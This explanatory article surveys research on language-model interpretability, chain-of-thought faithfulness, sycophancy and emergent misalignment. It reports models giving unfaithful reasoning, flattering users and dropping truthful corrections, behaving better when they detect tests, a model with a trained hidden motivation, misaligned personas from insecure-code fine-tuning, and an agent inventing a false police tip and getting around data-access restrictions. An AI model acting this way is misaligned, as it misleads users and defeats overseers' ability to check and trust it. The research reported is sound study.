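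They also fine-tuned networks trained on Othello to reproduce the board. The reproduced board was often wrong but allowed the same legal moves as the real one, as if the networks had kept only the information needed to determine those moves. Yet learning to predict moves helped with other questions about the board. After further training, one such network could tell which color had more discs 96% of the time, compared with 75% for a network without the earlier training.

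Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute the failure with orbits largely to two design choices. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 steps and given each step its own token, so the network had to learn which steps were close together, which it did only roughly. They also gave it a long history of positions. Newton's laws determine the next position from the last two, if those are close enough in time, but a network with a long history can fit an ellipse instead.

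Liu and colleagues trained a similar network on plain numbers, with some noise added to stop errors from building up. A probe recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly when the network could use 100 past positions, and the force almost perfectly when it could use only two. So this kind of network can learn Newton's description, but the researchers chose two positions because they already knew his laws. The network that used 100 positions predicted orbits better, so anyone choosing by accuracy would have picked the one that learned Kepler's description.

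### Small networks and large language models

All these networks are small and were trained on one kind of sequence, so they may be a poor guide to large language models. The taxi models' training data contained no sentences about Manhattan, whereas a large model has learned from maps described in words, travel guides and much else. Both studies by Vafa and colleagues therefore also test large models.

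The 2024 study gave the models puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 was right every time when the clues settled who sat where. In another test, two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, and a model passed if it allowed the same further clues after both. GPT-4 passed only 21% of these tests, and the best of the eight models, Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion parameters, passed 53%.

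In the 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues gave 450 positions of a planet, and the force at ten of them, to OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, without saying that the numbers were forces. Most of the models' predictions of the force at the other positions were poor. These models had learned from plenty of text about gravity. A model that tried Newton's law could have worked out the missing constant from a single example, so they evidently failed to recognize that the law applied. But the test covered only five solar systems, and each model had to write out hundreds of numbers, which is itself a source of errors.

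Newer models have since replaced all of these. GPT-6 Astra did very well in the invented worlds of CausalDS, but it was given a description and data, so its results don't show whether a model forms an accurate picture of a world from sequences alone during training.

The lack of a correct internal map hardly matters for taxi directions, because an assistant can look up a real map. It matters more in genetics and chemistry, where scientists train similar models on sequences in the hope of discovering something new, and may have no correct description of the underlying structure to check the models against.

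## What can be seen inside a model when it adds 36 and 59

A simple sum is easier to check than a planet's orbit because most people have learned a method. To add 36 and 59, they add the 6 and the 9, write down the 5 and carry the 1. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, does this sum when it has to answer at once.

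Researchers found that the model used two parallel paths, neither of which carried a 1. One estimated the size of the sum by combining "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get roughly 92. The other used only the last digits and contained a memorized rule that a 6 and a 9 give a number ending in 5. Together they gave the right answer, 95, which is the number ending in 5 closest to 92.

The researchers asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones, "carried the 1, then added the tens". Schools teach this method, but the researchers had traced a different one inside the model. The same two paths also produced the 95 in the longer conversation, so the model hadn't switched methods.

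A model's explanation of how it got an answer can therefore differ from what it did, even when the answer is right and the explanation sounds sensible. The model learned to explain carrying from the many explanations in its training data. It learned to add because training strengthened whatever made correct sums more likely, and that process didn't give it a description of the method it ended up with.

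Tracing also showed that the part of the model that handles "a 6 plus a 9" was unexpectedly active in a list of scientific references, just before the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 1 came out in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced that part's activity with the pattern for "a 9 plus a 9", the model predicted 1998.

### Three concepts in two neurons

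Anthropic can see every parameter of its own models, but a parameter only determines how strongly one part of the network affects another, and the parts seldom have a clear meaning. A neuron, the smallest unit, outputs a single number and may be active for several unrelated subjects.

Researchers look for features, which are patterns of activity across many neurons that stand for something a person can name, such as "ends in 6" or "Texas". Lindsey and colleagues admit that the idea is still fuzzy. One reason to look at patterns rather than single neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons.

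Suppose a network has only two neurons but needs three features, for French, rabbits and addition. It could give them these patterns:

- French: (1, 0)
- Rabbits: (−0.5, 0.87)
- Addition: (−0.5, −0.87)

The features' patterns, drawn as arrows, point in three directions, 120 degrees apart. We can read how active a feature is by multiplying each neuron's activity by the matching number in the feature's pattern, adding the two results, and counting a negative total as zero. For a text about rabbits, the reading for rabbits is (−0.5 × −0.5) + (0.87 × 0.87), or about 1. The reading for French is −0.5, which counts as zero.

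| Subject of the text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | French reading | Rabbits reading | Addition reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Rabbits | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Addition | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| French and rabbits | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neuron 1 reacts to all three subjects, so no single subject describes it. The readings are correct when one feature is active, too weak when two are, and useless when all three are. The arrangement works only because few texts are about French, rabbits and addition at once. Real models have thousands of neurons in each layer, so they can hold a very large number of patterns that barely interfere with one another.

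### Finding the patterns

In a real model, nobody knows the patterns in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a separate, simpler network that tries to find them:

1. Researchers run a large amount of text through the model and record the activity at one layer, a list of numbers *x*.
2. The autoencoder turns *x* into a much longer list, *a*, with one number for each possible feature. Most of these numbers should be zero.
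3. It then multiplies each feature's number by that feature's pattern and adds everything up. The result, *x̂*, is its reconstruction of *x*.
4. Training adjusts the autoencoder to reduce ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*a*₁ + *a*₂ + ...). The first part penalizes a poor reconstruction, and the second penalizes the use of many features at once. The researchers choose λ, which sets the balance.
5. They read the passages that activate a feature most strongly and give it a name.

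In the example with two neurons, the autoencoder could reconstruct the activity (−0.5, 0.87) with a single feature, rabbits, at strength 1.

The reconstruction is never perfect, and the part it misses is left unlabelled. A good reconstruction can also come from the wrong features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading designs on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of the designs found only 7–9% of those features, although their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. Artificial data may differ from the activity of a real model. But a real model comes with no list of true features, so researchers could measure how accurate a reconstruction was without being able to tell how many of the true features it had found.

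### Warnings from the time of BERT

Naming a feature after its strongest examples is risky too, as Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). The sentences that most strongly activated a single neuron in BERT often had an obvious theme, but the same neuron often seemed to have a different theme when the sentences came from another collection of text. The same illusion appeared for patterns across several neurons, so it could affect features as well. It is safer to look at weaker examples and several kinds of text before choosing a name.

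Researchers had a similar dispute over attention, the part of a network that moves information between tokens. For each token, attention gives the other tokens weights that add up to 1. If a network judges a film review to be negative and puts most of the weight on "awful", the weights seem to explain the judgement. Pictures of such weights became popular with BERT. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes how researchers soon argued over whether the weights explained anything.

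Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace, in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), found that they could often change the attention weights drastically with almost no effect on the prediction. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that Jain and Wallace had picked new weights separately for each example, which a trained network can't do, and that an explanation can be useful without being the only possible one. Both teams used older networks than BERT. Their dispute was partly about what counts as an explanation, but attention weights show only where a network takes information from, not what it does with it.

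### From Dallas to Austin

To explain an answer, researchers also have to know how features affect one another. The tool behind the addition example is the attribution graph, a diagram of the features that led to one particular token. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how to make one:

1. They train a relative of the sparse autoencoder, called a transcoder. It predicts the output of the model's feed-forward blocks, using features that are mostly inactive. The one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.
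2. They swap the feed-forward blocks for the transcoder, which gives a replacement model built from features.
3. For the prompt they want to study, they measure the replacement's errors and add them back in as "error nodes", which have no meaning. They also copy the original model's attention weights. On that prompt, the replacement now gives exactly the same output as the original.
4. They calculate the direct effect of each feature on each later one, which is the first feature's strength times the weight of the connection. If "Texas" has a strength of 2 and its connection to "say Austin" has a weight of 0.3, it adds 0.6 to the input of "say Austin".
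5. They remove whatever contributes little. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and 80% of the explained behavior. Hundreds of nodes may remain, so they sort related features into groups by hand.
6. They return to the original model and change some features to test whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In the graph, "Dallas" activated "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together promoted "Austin". The researchers then replaced the Texas features in the original model with those for California, and it answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model combined two facts without writing out the intermediate step. The model also had a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin", which operated alongside the two-step route.

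The researchers also asked the model for a line to rhyme with one ending in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active before the model began the second line, so it was planning ahead even though it writes one token at a time. When the researchers inserted features for a different word in 25 poems, the model ended the line with that word in 70% of cases. They found signs of planning in only about half of the poems they studied.

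The last step of the procedure matters because the graph describes the replacement model, which only approximates the original. In a smaller, 18-layer model, the replacement without error nodes chose the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts. Error nodes make the outputs match, but two networks can produce the same output by different means. The tests in the original model aren't perfect either. To make the model give synonyms instead of opposites, the researchers had to raise the synonym features to six times their usual strength, a level it would not normally encounter.

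Because the attention weights are copied, the graph also can't show why attention moved information from one token to another, only that it did.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are some of those successes, and even these graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The examples therefore show that such mechanisms exist in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but are a poor guide to how common the mechanisms are.

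### Michael Batkin and Michael Jordan

One of these graphs suggests why a model sometimes makes up an answer and sometimes declines. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", and it added "Pickleball". No well-known athlete has that name, so this was a guess. But when they asked the same thing as a question in a chat, the model answered that it couldn't find any record of him.

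In the chat, a group of "can't answer" features was active by default, and features for unfamiliar names strengthened them. A question about Michael Jordan activated features for familiar names and known answers, which suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model replied "Basketball". Switching on the same "known answer" features for Michael Batkin made the model name a sport seemingly at random, sometimes chess.

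This arrangement can go wrong when a model recognizes a name but can't supply the fact requested. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he hadn't written. Some features for familiar names were active and had weakened the "can't answer" features. When the researchers suppressed the familiar-name features, the model declined to answer. Without any intervention, it also declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, one of the study's authors.

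Whether the model answers thus seems to depend partly on whether the name is familiar, which is a poor guide to whether the answer will be correct. This would help explain why confident errors are common on subjects about which a model has only partial information. But this description of the circuit is incomplete, since switching on the "unknown name" features for Michael Jordan did not make the model decline to answer. The study also covers only one model, from 2024.

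### Reading the chain of thought

Tracing one answer takes an expert an hour or two, and it does not always work. Reading a model's chain of thought is much quicker. There is also some reason to trust it more than the model's explanation about carrying the 1, which the model wrote after answering. A model writes its chain of thought before answering and can use it to reach the answer.

A chain of thought is faithful if it describes what actually led to the answer. Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023) tested for faithfulness with multiple-choice questions. In the solved examples in the prompt, the right answer was always under the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed this pattern on the next question, even when it led to a wrong answer, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The written reasoning supported the chosen answer and hardly ever mentioned the pattern.

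Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on reasoning models in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*. They put hints in the prompt, such as a statement that the answer was C, and looked at cases where the model switched to the hinted answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only about 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) reports that rewarding right answers in training made the reasoning more faithful at first, but the improvement soon levelled off.

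Attribution graphs can sometimes show how a model reached an answer when its written steps do not. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, in a prompt where the user claimed to have got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5. The real cosine is about 0.755, and the graph showed that the model had got 0.8 by dividing the user's answer by 5. When the researchers changed the user's answer, the written steps changed to match. In an easier problem, which used the square root of 0.64, the model calculated the root as it claimed to, and a wrong suggestion from the user did not change its final answer.

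Some unfaithful reasoning is easier to spot. Barez and colleagues describe a model that miscalculates the longest side of a triangle as 16 and then uses the correct length, 13, a few lines later without mentioning the change. Anyone who reads the steps can see that they don't lead to the answer. Readers can't spot a hidden shortcut this way, because the written steps may all be correct.

Tests with hints may well overstate how unfaithful chains of thought are, as Zaman and Srivastava warn in work cited by Barez and colleagues. A chain of thought that omits a hint is incomplete, but the rest of it may still describe how the model checked the answer. The tests also use hints that a model can follow without any reasoning, such as by copying the letter C. Since copying takes no written steps, the model doesn't need to mention the hint.

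Models are less able to leave their use of a hint out of their written reasoning when the task is harder. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) compares two kinds of hint in eleven models. The simple hint gives the letter directly, while the complex one gives a calculation whose result stands for a letter, so that a result of 2 would mean C. Models that need written steps to do the calculation reveal that they are using the hint, and this held across all eleven. Written reasoning becomes a less reliable way to detect use of the hint as models get better at working without written steps.

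Hu and colleagues conclude from several studies that reasoning models are more faithful than other models but still far from perfect. The problem also occurs without planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) documents many cases in which Qwen3-8B, a small open model, gave misleading or incomplete reasoning in response to ordinary chat prompts.

A chain of thought that reveals a bad plan is useful evidence, but one that looks innocent is much weaker evidence because the model may have left something out. Many researchers overlook this difference. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 on chains of thought. In 21.7% of them, including 14 of the 35 medical papers, researchers relied on the chain of thought as an account of what the model was really doing.

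### Simple probes against sparse autoencoders

A model's written reasoning can mislead, so researchers also try to look inside the model, but the tools for this have had setbacks too. At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) tested whether sparse autoencoders help with a practical task, detecting users' harmful requests to a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. Some requests included jailbreaks, wording designed to get around a model's safety training. The researchers thought a detector built on a few meaningful features would work better on jailbreaks it hadn't been trained on.

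Detectors built from the autoencoder's features did worse than a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the model's activity with weights learned from labelled examples. The probe was almost perfect even on new jailbreaks. A detector that used one feature couldn't even learn the training examples. With about 20 features, it worked on familiar kinds of requests but was clearly worse than the probe on new ones. Training the autoencoder further on chats closed only about half of the gap. Probes also did worse when given only the autoencoder's reconstruction, so the autoencoder had probably thrown away some relevant information.

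Smith and colleagues gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority as a result, though they don't consider them useless. A probe can find only what someone has already thought to look for and labelled, but they had used the autoencoder to discover that the harmful and harmless prompts in their data differed in formatting, for example in whether a prompt ended with a bracket. They corrected this before the comparison. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods could do this kind of check about as well.

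### Turning activity into words

Two methods from 2026 produce words that people can read directly. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes the first, which uses two extra copies of a language model. One turns the original model's activity at some point into a short text, and the other tries to reconstruct the activity from that text alone. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction. The design resembles a sparse autoencoder, with ordinary language in place of the list of features.

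Anthropic used the method to check whether Claude models recognized safety tests. In a test of destructive actions during programming, the texts contained signs of such recognition in 16% of cases, although the model's own output never mentioned it. The figure was 26% on a standard programming benchmark and below 1% in real conversations. These figures may be too high or too low. The copy that writes the texts is a capable language model, and it could have inferred from the contents that it was looking at a test.

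A second experiment used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Anthropic had trained to have a hidden motivation, which caused dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. Auditors without access to the training data discovered the motivation in 12–15% of attempts with the new method, and in under 3% with only other tools. The method's texts sometimes contain invented details, such as phrases that never occurred in the conversation, so Anthropic looks for recurring themes instead of trusting single statements. It has used the method this way to examine Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before release. Producing hundreds of tokens for every point in a conversation takes too much computation for routine monitoring.

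The second method is the Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each layer, the researchers measured how a small change in activity affects the probability of every token, now or later in the text, and averaged the results over 1,000 prompts. The lens uses these averages to turn the activity at any point into a ranked list of words that the model is more likely to write. While Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the list included "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the answer. In a model trained to write malicious code, the list included "secretly" and "trick".

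The lens covers only concepts that fit into a single token, and its output is mostly unreadable for roughly the first third of the layers. Outside Anthropic, Neel Nanda, who had worked on Google DeepMind's negative results, reproduced some of the findings on an open model. His reproduction appears in one of the outside commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues that Anthropic published. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* agrees that the method has found something significant, but warns that it is easy to read too much into explanations made after the results are in.

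The main argument for such tools is that a model that behaves well in a test may not do so in real use. With the lens, Anthropic's researchers found words like "fake" and "fictional" in the activity of models undergoing safety tests. When they removed the corresponding patterns, some models behaved maliciously where they had previously behaved well. Barez and colleagues report in their survey that researchers have also used a model's activity to detect implanted deceptive behavior, which standard behavioral tests can miss.

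The same survey nevertheless concludes that interpretability is "not a panacea" and should be one safeguard among several. If researchers search a replacement model for signs of deception and find none, the original may still contain them. A capable model might also learn to represent its plans in a form that the tools can't read. Lindsey and colleagues likewise write that if attribution graphs revealed no problem, this would be only very modest evidence that a model is safe, because there is a significant chance that the method would have missed one.

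## The flattering GPT-4o update and the difficulty of steering a model

Because developers can't yet read a model's plans reliably from its internals, they control it mainly by choosing what to reward in training and then testing the result. They want three things from this control:

- The model does what people ask.
- Developers can change one behavior without disturbing others.
- Developers can predict what the model will do in situations they haven't tested.

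A model can meet one of these aims and miss another. For example, a chatbot that follows instructions well may start praising bad ideas after an update meant only to make it friendlier.

### From GPT-3 to InstructGPT

GPT-3 often didn't do what people asked. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) attributes this partly to the model's training, which taught it to predict text from the internet rather than to carry out tasks. In one of OpenAI's examples, GPT-3 was asked for a short explanation of the moon landing for a six-year-old, and it responded with similar requests, such as to explain evolution to a six-year-old. That is a reasonable continuation, since the prompt could easily have come from a list of exercises.

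Ouyang and colleagues made the InstructGPT models by fine-tuning GPT-3 on contractors' answers and rankings. Given the same prompt, InstructGPT began to describe the landing. People preferred the full-sized version's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included solved examples. On tasks like summarizing, where the answer should use only the text in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases and GPT-3 in 41%. OpenAI estimated that this training took less than 2% of the computation and data of pretraining, so it probably did more to bring out abilities GPT-3 already had than to teach new ones.

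The training also made InstructGPT worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests of reading and translation, though Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced these losses by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text back in. OpenAI warned that a model that follows instructions better may be easier to misuse, because it may follow harmful instructions too. InstructGPT could still fail to notice that a request rested on a false premise.

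### The April 2025 update

Training on approval can also make a model sycophantic, meaning it tells users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good advice. The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI began releasing on 24 April 2025. GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. In one widely shared example, it congratulated someone who said they had stopped taking psychiatric medication.

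OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used newer data and its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

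A made-up example shows how harmless changes can add up. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, while users' clicks favor the flattering answer by 3 points. If the clicks have weight *w*, the frank answer's total advantage is

1 − 3*w*

With a weight of 0.2, the frank answer is still ahead by 0.4 points, so training reinforces it. If a second change favors flattery by the same amount as the first, the frank answer falls behind by 0.2 points and training reinforces the flattering answer instead.

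Neither of OpenAI's two accounts gives the real weights or describes retraining the model without the clicks, so it is unclear how much of the problem the clicks caused. The shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blames too much focus on short-term feedback, which is consistent with the longer account but no more specific.

Before the release, the automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's release tests did not include one for sycophancy, and the company went ahead because of the users' reactions. The user trial was a poor check on flattery because it measured whether users liked the answers. The new training signal measured the same thing, so a model that had learned to please people would do well on both.

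By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The rollback also removed the improvements OpenAI had been trying to make. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to treat concerns about a model's personality as a possible reason to block its release.

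### How approval turns into flattery

A small preference among the people who rate answers can become a strong habit in the model. A reward model usually gives each answer a score, *r*, and training fits the scores to the raters' choices using this formula:

*P*(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(*r*_B − *r*_A))

Suppose raters choose a flattering answer over an equally good frank one 55% of the time. The flattering answer then scores higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. Because the flattering answer scores higher every time, training the language model to earn high scores keeps pushing it towards flattery, rather than teaching it to flatter 55% of the time. Developers usually limit how far the model can move from its starting point, which weakens the effect but doesn't reverse it.

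Sycophancy also has sources other than approval. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) tested 741 saved versions of 30 open models, from early pretraining to release. In one test, a user admits to putting peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. The researchers wrote the assistant's first verdict themselves, such as "wrong". They then measured how much more likely the model was to change that verdict after the user disagreed than after a neutral remark.

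Most of the models already gave in to users before the later stages of training. In OLMo-3 7B, the effect of the user's disagreement rose from 24 to 59 percentage points late in pretraining, soon after its developers added texts containing instructions. Later training raised or lowered the average effect by about 11 points in a typical model. It had a much clearer influence on which questions a model gave in on, and models with the same pretraining gave in on different questions.

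This is good evidence that removing human ratings wouldn't remove sycophancy. It doesn't rule out that the ratings contributed to the flattery in the GPT-4o update, because changing a verdict under pressure is different from offering unprompted praise, and the study didn't include GPT-4o.

### Advice about quarrels

Flattery is hard to measure when there is no correct answer to compare it with. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues used people's judgments as the standard. They counted how often each of 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' average was 48% higher, apparently in percentage points. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers vote on who is in the wrong.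 Readers had blamed the writer in all of these posts, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people to test whether this matters. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. Those with a flattering chatbot felt about 25% more "in the right" than those with a frank one, and were about 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where people read a single reply about an imagined dispute. In one of these, telling people that the reply came from a person rather than an AI made no significant difference.

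People still rated the flattering replies higher and trusted them more, so a company that trains its models on such ratings rewards the behavior that made people less willing to apologize.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, reached a more reassuring result with about 1,500 people and 30 decisions, such as how much money to invest or to give to a stranger. People first stated which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot. About 62% of the considerations the chatbot raised supported the person's leaning. Yet among people who leaned in opposite directions, those who used the chatbot ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who didn't. Of the 249 experts surveyed, 82% had predicted that the chatbot would drive people apart.

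Even slanted advice can contain facts and objections that people hadn't considered. When the researchers told the chatbot to be more supportive, the supporting share rose to 77% and the two groups no longer moved closer together, so flattery did make the advice less useful.

The two studies are compatible, because Cheng and colleagues compared flattering advice with frank advice, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared it with no advice. Flattering advice may be worse than frank advice and still better than none. The studies also involved different decisions, and a chatbot can more easily supply a missing fact about an investment than about a quarrel when it has heard only one side.

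The studies' results also seem to conflict on what users want, since people in the second one found the more flattering chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable. But that chatbot was more flattering than any ordinary model the researchers tested, so people may like the amount of flattery they already get without wanting more.

### Are models becoming more sycophantic?

Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies, including Claude Fable 5.1 and several versions of GPT-5.6. All of them gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Since 2024, the share of arguments supporting the user's leaning has fallen by 0.24 percentage points a year, which is indistinguishable from no change.

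This measures only the first reply. In *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a language model plays a stubborn user who insists on a false claim or a stereotype for up to 25 turns. The tested model counts as giving way if it states the claim as true without qualification. In one conversation, the user insisted that traffic lights detect cars by weight. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly answered that the sensors detect metal, but it gave way on the twelfth turn. In its chain of thought, it described agreeing as a lie and planned a correction, but it left the correction out of its reply.

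The table gives the share of 100 conversations of each kind in which a model had given way.

| Model | False claim, 5 turns | False claim, 25 turns | Stereotype, 5 turns | Stereotype, 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

The figures for false claims include a few questions, between 2 and 8 for each model, that the model got wrong from the start.

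These totals can only rise, because each conversation ends when the model gives way, so they don't establish that models weaken as a conversation goes on. On false claims, GPT-5.6 Terra gave way in 25 of 100 conversations during the first five turns, in 20 of the remaining 75 during the next five, and in 7 of the remaining 42 during the last five. Its risk of giving way fell from 25% in the first five turns to about 17% in the last five. This doesn't rule out weakening either, because the questions that lasted longest were probably those where the model's confidence was highest. The total matters more to a user, and because it keeps rising, a short test misses many failures.

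*Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) found no consistent effect of conversation length on sycophancy in five models that can also process images. Grok 4.2's reasoning was sycophantic in 37% of tests with a single message but only 11% of those with several. Mistral Small 4 also did slightly better in the longer tests, while the other three models did worse.

Some kinds of sycophancy have decreased in newer models. Newer GPT and Claude models, for example, agreed less when a user added "right?" to a claim. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT in 20-turn conversations with a simulated user who had delusional or conspiratorial ideas. On the ChatGPT website, harmful behavior such as flattery or reinforcing a delusion was about three times as common with GPT-4o as with GPT-5, though GPT-5 still rarely contradicted the user.

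Their study also gives a reason to be careful with all these comparisons. GPT-4o behaved almost twice as badly through the interface for programmers, which most researchers use, as on the website. When Kirgis and colleagues tested the model through that interface again two months later, its behavior had reversed completely. On the evidence so far, sycophancy is common in the models of 2026, and its overall level hasn't clearly changed since 2024.

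### Insecure code and harmful advice

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can also change a model's behavior in seemingly unrelated areas. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer programming requests with code that had security flaws the users hadn't asked for. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports that the models then gave malicious advice and behaved deceptively on subjects unrelated to code. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model for programming, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025).

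Two control experiments help narrow down the cause. Models fine-tuned on secure code didn't change in this way, so training on code wasn't enough to produce the effect. Models fine-tuned on insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes didn't change either, which suggests that the harm came from what the examples implied about the assistant rather than from the flawed code itself.

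Fine-tuning on examples of secretly flawed code might strengthen a general pattern of bad behavior, which would fit this result well. Pretraining text contains many kinds of character, and someone who secretly puts flaws in a customer's program is likely to be dishonest in other ways too. *Follow the Gradient* cites work by Wang and colleagues, who used sparse autoencoders to compare models before and after fine-tuning. They found "misaligned persona" features whose activity predicted the harmful behavior, and changing that activity changed the behavior.

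Minegishi and colleagues offer a complementary explanation based on superposition. Features share neurons, as French, rabbits and addition did in the example with two neurons, so training that strengthens one feature can also affect others with similar patterns. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* instead describes the effect as an erosion of the model's earlier safety training. If so, not all fine-tuning on code causes this erosion, because the controls didn't show it.

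None of these explanations yet lets a developer predict everything that a new set of training examples will change. A company that fine-tuned a model on poor code and then tested only its programming could easily miss the harmful advice.

### A false tip about a murder

Predicting a model's behavior matters more when the model works as an agent, using tools to act on websites or other systems, because its actions can affect people before anyone checks them. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page had a form for tips.

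The model wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of the instructions, which prohibited logging in, entering personal data, buying anything and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". The police system flagged the tip as spam and nobody investigated it. The police still criticized Anthropic for taking two months to report it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

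The model was carrying out the task it had been given, and whether it broke a rule depends on whether a false tip counts as "destructive". Most people would know, without being told, not to invent evidence about a murder. Developers can't list every such case in advance, so they depend on the model to apply a rule sensibly to situations the rule doesn't mention.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the tip, as well as cases in which Claude ran commands on outside servers or got around restrictions on data access. Some involved US government websites. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found so far had minimal real-world impact, but it switched off live internet access in its internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior.

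Such actions can add up even if they are rare. A model that broke a rule in one of every 1,000 runs would break it about 1,000 times in a million runs, but a test of 50 runs would probably miss the problem.

Models also increasingly detect when they are being tested, which makes tests a weaker guide to their behavior in real use. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 generally complied better with safety expectations when it suspected a test, according to a news report by the Indian broker Upstox.

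## Fifty published findings tested again on newer models

The results of even a careful test apply only to the models tested, which developers soon replace. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, measured how quickly published findings go out of date as a result. The two Stanford researchers repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited findings on 20 models, large and small, which eight developers had released between July 2024 and September 2026. Within 15 months of publication, most of the findings had disappeared or become much weaker.

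### When a finding counts as expired

For each finding, Queen and Zou compare the effect in newer models with the effect in the original paper:

*e* = effect in newer models ÷ effect in the original paper

An *e* of 1 means the effect is as strong as it was originally, and 0 means it has disappeared. To get one figure from 20 models, they fit a trend line to the results by release date and read off its value for 30 September 2026. They classify a finding as expired if *e* is 0.2 or less, and otherwise as weakened, persisted or strengthened.

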